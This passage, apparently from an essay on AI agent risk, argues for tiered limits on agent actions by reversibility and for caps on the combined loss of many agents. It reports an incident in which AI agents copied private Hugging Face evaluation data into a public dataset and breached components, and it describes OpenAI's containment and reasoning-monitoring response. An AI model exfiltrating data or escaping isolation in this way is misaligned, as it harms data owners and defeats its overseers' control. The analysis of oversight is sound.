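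Speed is hardest to give up when the opponent is also a machine. OpenAI expects attackers who use AI to work faster and coordinate better than human attackers, and says defences must operate as fast as the agents. A defensive agent that waits for a person to confirm each step could lose to an attacker that does not wait. But its owner could let it block connections without approval, since a person can restore them later, and still require approval before it deletes data.

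The same distinction helps with other agents. A company can set high limits for work it can reverse, such as drafts and changes to a separate copy of the code, and low limits for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The July agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace stolen credentials, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of published data. That copying would have used little of a cap that counted only computing time.

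After the incident, OpenAI began to isolate its agents more strictly and restrict their internet access, so that breaching one component is not enough for an agent to get out. It also requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at or above a certain capability whenever it trains or evaluates them with access to tools. It is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. None of the examples the company gives caps what a group of agents can do in total.

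Such measures are expensive, so there is reason to expect pressure against them. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research. A company that relaxes its limits will finish sooner than a cautious competitor, and most of the time nothing will go wrong, which will make the limits look unnecessary. Boeing's history with MCAS shows how a company can relax its limits without anyone deciding to accept more danger. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more authority to solve a handling problem at low speed but kept the same severity rating.

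With AI agents, the total possible loss can increase without anyone raising a limit. A company that goes from ten agents to a thousand, each with a $500 daily allowance, raises its possible daily loss from $5,000 to $500,000. Whoever approves the extra agents should therefore have to recalculate the total, and someone who does not gain from a higher total should have to approve it.
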